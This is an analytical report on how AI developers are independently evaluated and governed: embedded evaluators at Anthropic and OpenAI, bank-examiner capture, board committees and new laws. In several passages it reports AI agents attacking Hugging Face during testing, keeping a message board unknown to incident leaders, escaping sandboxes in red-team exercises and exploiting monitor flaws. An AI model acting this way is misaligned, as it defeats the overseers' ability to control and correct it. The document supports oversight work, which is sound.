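On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

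### From pledge to contract

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express that relies on two people familiar with the talks, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

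The same sources said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

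Outside evaluators have some bargaining power, because a company that has publicly promised independent evaluation needs credible evaluators. That power may shrink once the public loses interest, which is a reason to get good terms in writing early. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of this information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the information on the public's behalf and report their reasoned conclusions.

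Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's. The tiers let a company try out an evaluator before trusting it with more secrets, but they also give a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since the company it evaluates decides whether it moves up.

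### The terms side by side

The table compares three of the arrangements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The details for Apollo come from its announcement, as reported by thezvi and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Those for METR come from Anthropic's announcement, as reported by NDTV and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can use Slack, the company's internal messaging service, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

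| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026; OpenAI must approve the staff |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
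| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has authorized; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI provides to explain the context |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Agreed models, data and records; no Slack | Agreed models, tests and documents; no Slack |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce's own report, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
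| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Transluce, by contrast, says its access is not "employee-like".

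OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but they haven't settled its scope.

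Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and he has a point. Goodfire will help improve models more than judge them, so it needs independence less than Apollo does. Its work may be very useful, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as outside oversight.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and attestation. Attestation is formal confirmation from OpenAI, which Apollo often needs before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI declines to give it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

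A cooling-off period makes someone wait before taking a job that could create a conflict of interest. It can stop an assessor from carrying a developer's secrets straight to a competitor, or from going easy on a developer that might hire her. A ban on joining competitors would protect only the developer's secrets, so a developer that wants credible assessors should also agree not to hire them for a while.

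### Who can speak to the evaluators?

The most serious restriction at OpenAI is the list of approved contacts. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objected that employees help evaluators find their own blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Whether the evaluators or the company chooses the interviewees can affect what the evaluators learn. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of a company's 200 researchers know that a manager ignored an alarming test result. Evaluators who interview 20 researchers at random have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all five. It might do so unintentionally by choosing the people who are best at explaining their projects.

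Now suppose anyone may approach the evaluators in private, and each of the five has a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If employees fear for their jobs and each has only a 10% chance of approaching the evaluators, it falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Letting anyone approach the evaluators is therefore worth more than a long list of interviews, but only if employees feel safe doing so. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, one of them METR's main contact, makes it harder for employees to feel safe, whatever the reasons for the dismissal.

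The attestation rule is easier to defend. People make careless remarks in conversation, and an evaluator who published all of them would sometimes be wrong. When Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. But if a remark concerns a mistake by OpenAI's managers, OpenAI decides whether to confirm it. A neutral person, such as someone appointed by both sides, could check the records instead.

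### Narrow scope and small teams

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called that "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. Mikita Balesni, another, wrote that during his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

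Mother Jones makes a similar criticism and adds that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi objects more specifically that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Apollo can find out whether training gave a model an incentive to deceive, but it has no mandate to ask why a manager let a risky run continue. METR can ask that kind of question at Anthropic, where its remit includes incidents and practices.

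Others think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and to miss problems in the parts of the lab they never examine.

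These criticisms conflict. A team of six has a fair chance of testing four claims properly, but with access to the whole company it may see a little of everything and check almost none of it. The narrowness of Apollo's task is therefore not a fault in itself, though it would be if OpenAI had kept the most embarrassing questions off the list. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, because both sides had to agree on the scope.

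A good compromise would be to let the evaluators spend part of their time, say a quarter, examining anything they like. The company could still get answers to its own questions, but it couldn't be sure which of its other decisions they would examine. Transluce has a modest version of this freedom. It can ask for more access during its work, and although OpenAI can refuse, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

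### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. The company says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord on AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

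Security is a legitimate concern. A stolen training method could help a rival or a hostile government, and each additional person with access could leak it. That concern can justify making evaluators use company laptops on the premises, but it hardly justifies deciding which researchers they may talk to informally, because a researcher can discuss a safety worry without handing over any code.

Anthropic's example also weakens the argument. Anthropic has much the same secrets to protect as OpenAI, and it has let METR see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Anthropic may come to regret this, but OpenAI can't easily claim that no responsible company could allow such access.

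Evaluators have proposed several standards, but nobody has the authority to impose any, so the claim that there are none is only partly right. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could have adopted any of these for its first phase and changed them later.

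OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will give OpenAI a chance to show whether this really is a first phase. Transluce would see more models and learn how OpenAI uses its alignment test results in release decisions. The critics will have been too pessimistic if the assessment happens with broader access, but Korbak will look right if it is scaled back or delayed by a year.

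### What readers can check

Transluce will not start its six weeks of work until December, so it will finish in 2027. But two earlier reviews by METR already show that access and publication do not always go together.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The two evaluators were escorted and used devices that stayed in the building, but they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that agents could have used to evade the monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to reveal that it had done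 so. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

The review would probably have been worth doing even if nobody outside OpenAI had read it, because engineers could fix real flaws. That benefit depends mostly on the reviewers' access and hardly on publication. But the public also wants to know whether to trust OpenAI, and a summary that doesn't show where text was removed doesn't help much with that.

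METR's review of Anthropic went further. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how fast the company's models were improving. METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the review began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

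METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it included new, unreleased models. METR's access clearly changed the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the public version referred to the unreleased models by codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, which forbids publishing results about internal-only models, would seem to rule out a finding like this.

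Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted text which mattered more.

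One solution is for evaluators to share their unredacted findings with someone outside the developer's management, without publishing them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions there. The committee can then check whether the redacted passages contained trade secrets or just unfavorable findings. The committee is still part of OpenAI, so adding a second reader with no connection to the company would be better.

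### What happened to resident bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff with resident bank examiners is a good one, but it also points to the risk of capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. Capture can happen without bribery, through the same kind of daily contact that can lead a bank's own risk staff to adopt the bank's appetite for risk.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to work out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In a confidential 2009 report, he described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

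The pressure can also come from the examiner's own employer. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in 2012 after about seven months. She alleged that her superiors pressed her to change her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Whoever was right, the case shows that being paid by an outside employer is not enough to make an examiner independent, because that employer also had a relationship with Goldman to maintain.

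AI evaluators have already admitted to something similar. After the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. According to The Indian Express, this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They stood by their findings, and they deserve credit for telling readers. But a scrupulous evaluator might become a little gentler each year in this way, softening sentences so that developers will invite her back, because continued access is important.

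Evaluators can also be captured by the prospect of a job with the developer. In 2004, a US Senate inquiry reported that the lead government examiner at Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, and had taken a job there the following year. Congress then barred senior examiners, for one year after leaving government, from working for a bank they had recently examined. AI developers can pay far more than most nonprofits, and they have an obvious reason to hire an evaluator who has spent months learning their systems.

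Bank supervisors also rotate their staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally moves the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. Rotation limits how close the examiner can get to the bankers, but it also loses much of what she has learned. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this loss could be large in AI. During METR's 11-week review, its understanding of what might slow the company's progress changed several times. A team that left after six weeks might still have held one of the earlier, mistaken views.

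Staggering the replacements would help. If two members of a six-person team left each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four people would always be familiar with the developer.

Rotating evaluations between organizations may reveal more. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule, which let the researchers compare how strict the supervisors were with the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

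Nobody would have noticed the difference in ratings if the same agency had done every examination, though the study doesn't show which ratings were right. Developers could similarly have METR and Apollo take turns assessing the same risk, then publish both conclusions. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would make comparing developers harder, and an evaluator who has seen only one company can't tell whether its habits are normal.

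A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas a developer that dislikes the next report from an embedded evaluator such as METR can decline to renew the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost."

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic's condition that evaluators be financially and operationally independent also rules out holding equity in the company. Transluce meets the financial part of this condition at OpenAI, since neither it nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. Any evaluator who needs a developer's unreleased models will depend on the developer's operations to some degree. The parties can limit this dependence by agreeing on a fixed amount of computing power at the start. Otherwise, the developer could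 end unwelcome research by saying that no chips were available.

Accenture is a harder case because it was already Anthropic's commercial partner when Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September. In December 2025, the two companies had announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude so that the firm could help its clients use it. Accenture therefore makes money when businesses trust Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, and a business partner's reports are harder to trust.

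Faculty's engineers may test very well, and they could still be a good choice for finding faults that Anthropic wants to fix, because both companies have an interest in a product that works. Their interests diverge when a finding would delay a launch or frighten customers, and METR's findings deserve more weight on those questions.

An assessor that a developer might one day try to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even without a signed deal. For example, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information, which thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

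Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that payment strongly affects whether auditors report truthfully. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for being accurate. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

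The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the central fund alone. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a judgement that an AI model is unlikely to deceive its developers. But AI developers could copy most of the design. Each would pay into a fund according to its size, and somebody else would use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to a developer. A second team would check a sample of their work. Assigning evaluators by lottery would make less sense while so few organizations can do the job, but even a random choice among three qualified teams would be better than letting the developer pick.

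A fund would also help pay for larger teams, which nonprofits that refuse the developers' money can't easily afford. An evaluator that turns down payment now depends on donors, who may have their own views about AI and may lose interest. Relying on donors is a smaller conflict of interest than taking money from the company under assessment, but readers should know who the donors are.

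## What independence can boards, auditors and laws secure?

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with its managers' permission. A board can overrule those managers, and a law binds them without their consent. But directors and regulators learn about most safety problems from the same managers, so they may be less independent than they look.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

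In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation by appointing its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

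Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board and can demand protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a launch. A separate contract gives it an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that on these matters the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

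Unlike OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, the SSC can therefore overrule the chief executive. According to Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, thinks the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But they make those powers harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

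It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run. The memorandum lets it oversee both development and deployment, but gives it explicit power to halt only releases. A pause in training might count as a protective measure, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to halt. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

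### Paul Christiano joins

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Every other member of the SSC therefore also supervised a business that needed to make money, even though they could consider only the mission when serving on the committee.

That month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the corporation's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also advises CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, but will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI there, which limits the expertise he can offer the government.

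In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Few new directors are so blunt in public about the company they are joining. But he will now learn things that he has to keep confidential, so the public may hear less from him about OpenAI. He seems to have anticipated this, because he asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

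Christiano's appointment also gives the Foundation two directors, counting Kolter, who don't serve on the corporation's board. Delaware required at least two within a year of the restructuring. California's version of the requirement refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. That reading seems strained, but it would have required another existing director to give up a seat on the corporation's board.

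### Who approved the restarts?

The best public evidence that the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the SSC, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

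We know less about its part in the pauses that followed. After discovering the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided job by job what could resume, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments four days later.

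During its 11-day training pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew the fault was a security risk, but had not released a new version. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

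OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still have been a route that a persistent agent could exploit. Someone had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, just as someone does before a release. The pressure to accept it is similar too, because a pause leaves researchers waiting and expensive chips underused. Someone outside research should therefore make the decision or at least confirm it.

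The SSC is the obvious body to approve restarts. OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked another company, and the committee's right of approval presumably covers that decision. Yet OpenAI's announcements of 18 August and 1 September do not mention the SSC. The company said in July that the committee was overseeing its review of the attack, and wrote in November that its safety decisions may be "overseen by" the committee. The SSC may have approved every restart in private. OpenAI could settle the question by naming whoever approved each one.

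### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the agreements a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but still considered the result contrary to the company's charitable mission. In September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined, the campaign reviewed each commitment. It rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on several others, including the rule that directors consider only the mission and the duty to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs.

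The complaint about staff is the more convincing of the two. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has anyone overseeing the corporation full time, although it had hired people to give out grants. The SSC's members are part-time directors. To check whether a training cluster was really cut off from the internet, they would probably have to ask the engineers who had said it was.

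The agreements require the corporation to supply reasonable resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the SSC has no staff, that may be because the Foundation has not asked for any. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, which would receive the request.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This may show how he sees the division of work, but he was answering a question about research staff, so it doesn't prove that he has forgotten the SSC. Not For Private Gain still finds the remark worrying, which is understandable.

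The campaign's case on the mission-only rule is weaker. It argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that this casts doubt on whether the corporation puts safety first. But directors who never considered profit can still fail to prevent an accident because they never heard about the danger. Minutes of their meetings would be much better evidence. The campaign also notes that two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may want a reliable product, but also wants new models soon.

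The Foundation answered one complaint, intentionally or not, by appointing Christiano. In its announcement, it says governance is stronger with people who will "challenge prevailing assumptions", but doesn't mention any staff for the committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed the arrangement so that the number they elect would grow to a majority of the board. They have chosen directors including Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix.

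The trustees also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and Anthropic's 2025 safety policy provided for some high-risk cases to go to them as well. But they can't stop a model's launch themselves. If they learned on Wednesday that staff had skipped an important test before a Friday launch, they could replace a director, but the new director would then have to persuade the rest of the board to overrule the chief executive. In the same situation, the SSC could order OpenAI to delay the launch.

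On the other hand, the trustees don't have to divide their loyalty between a charity and a company, as most of the Foundation's directors do. This makes the trust better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a board coming to care more about growth than safety. It still depends on choosing directors who would notice such problems, and someone who has run a software company successfully might not.

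A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, so it makes sense to have some way of correcting it. But the trust may be weakest when it is most needed, because investors are most likely to unite against the trustees when a decision threatens to cost them a lot of money.

### Directors depend on what managers tell them

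A director can have no financial ties to a company and still see only what its managers choose to show her. Under the agreements, for example, Kolter may attend the corporation's board meetings, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. But these terms give him no right to hear about a problem that managers haven't reported to those directors.

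In the summer of 2026, bad news seems to have stopped well short of the SSC. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the agents' message board in early July. Unless somebody bypassed those leaders, the SSC could not have known either, even if nobody hid anything from it.

Worrying facts can easily be lost on their way to the board, as an example with invented figures shows. If each fact must pass through four people between an engineer and the board, and each person passes on 80% of the facts they receive, only 41% reach the directors (0.8⁴). If an auditor who reads the original records independently finds half of all such facts and reports them to the board, the share rises to 70% (1 − 0.59 × 0.5). An auditor who reads only the managers' summaries for the board would not raise this share.

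OpenAI's earlier board had trouble getting information and enforcing its decisions. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss him, later said that on several occasions he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

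A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety, so the case is poor evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model. But it shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may have little effect if the employees and investors side with him.

The board's independence mostly protects directors from being overruled or dismissed by the managers they supervise. To judge a model well, they also need a few people of their own who can read the logs, question engineers and watch a test. Transluce's promise to give the SSC its unredacted findings will help, but Transluce will see only what OpenAI agrees to show it.

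### What an internal auditor could do

Besides his article on the three lines model, Schuett has written one arguing that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Its auditors would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board, usually through an audit committee. They could also receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity would be worth auditing. Auditors would randomly sample alerts from the monitoring system, including some from weeks when an important run was behind schedule. They would compare the time of each alert with the time the activity stopped, and read the reasons staff gave for letting any of it continue. If staff followed the rule less often in those weeks, the auditors would report it to the board, which no manager would have an incentive to do.

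The auditors would have more trouble saying whether 30 minutes is the right limit. An accountant can check a company's books against settled accounting rules, but nobody has equivalent rules for AI safety. An auditor might confirm that staff ran every test their framework required, yet be unable to tell whether those tests would detect a deceptive model. The board could then mistake confirmation that staff followed the procedure for an assessment of the model's danger. Better auditors would reduce the problem, but the few people who could judge such tests are the ones developers most want to hire for research.

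Schuett also argues that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on the auditors' ability to recognize a bad practice. These limits are good reasons to start with narrow questions of fact, such as whether a test took place, whether a pause happened on time and whether a promised repair was made.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do. It isn't publicly known whether these auditors examine tests for dangerous capabilities or mainly look at finance and legal compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have described any internal audit of their safety work. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that the corporation would have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists. Such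 a committee would also need auditors to do the work.

A stock market listing might secure some independence. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not. If OpenAI lists on the New York Stock Exchange, its directors could extend the internal auditors' work to safety at little extra cost.

### What the rules require

Governments have mostly asked developers to explain what they do about safety, and much less to protect the people who do the work or make the judgements. The table compares five sets of rules, leaving out the incident-reporting deadlines described earlier.

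| Rule | Main requirement | Safety functions it touches | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assign responsibility for each part of risk management; use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Risk assessment and sign-off, misuse safeguards, incident review; alignment research indirectly | Judgement and staff |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Risk assessment and sign-off, misuse safeguards, incident review | Disclosure, and staff who report dangers |
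| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, under a state oversight office | Risk assessment and sign-off, misuse safeguards, incident review | Disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Mainly risk assessment and sign-off; others if the auditor examines them | Judgement |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Mainly risk assessment and sign-off | Judgement, without legal force |

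The EU code comes closest to the three lines model. It separates the roles of owning a risk, overseeing it, monitoring it and assuring the board that risk management works, and gives a head of internal audit as an example of the last role. Signatories also promise the people in these roles enough money, information and computing power, as well as the independence to assess risks without bias. A written promise of computing power could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, though the code doesn't set an amount or single out alignment research.

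The code normally requires developers to have outside evaluators test a new model. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches properly and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while so few organizations can do this testing, but it also weakens a developer's incentive to help new ones start. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that do sign use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

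California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a framework how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors and how they govern themselves. The state can penalize developers that break their own frameworks. This holds them to their commitments but also gives them a reason to commit to less.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires it to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI later wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version that has no such rule and mainly covers models that customers use. When OpenAI published the newer framework in May 2026, it said that the older one remained the foundation of its approach. But if the campaign has read the two documents correctly, OpenAI can drop its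 promise to stop development without breaking the framework that California enforces.

OpenAI has also called for a stricter SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself was not running the monitors that read its models' reasoning on the evaluations concerned. A legal requirement would make its competitors pay for monitoring too, which may be part of the appeal, but it would still be useful.

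New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model and puts the oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has experience examining powerful companies because it already supervises banks, but it will need to hire people who can examine AI models.

Illinois' SB 315 adds the annual audit that California and New York leave out. If auditors only check whether a developer kept to its own framework, a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing developers' frameworks and publishing the differences.

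The White House accord has the weakest enforcement of the five and creates no legal duty. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September. For OpenAI, which already has the SSC, the accord would mainly add an outside auditor. The company's embedded assessments don't quite fill that role, because OpenAI had to agree to the scope of each one, and an auditor should be free to examine anything that might be wrong.

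American financial auditing offers a better model for both Illinois and the accord. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's outside auditor, which management had often chosen before. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a public body to inspect the auditors. Under similar rules, the SSC would choose OpenAI's safety auditor, Accenture could not audit Anthropic while selling services built on Claude, and a government inspector would recheck some audits. However, the first AI safety auditors will have to help write their own standards, whereas accounting standards had existed for decades when Congress acted.
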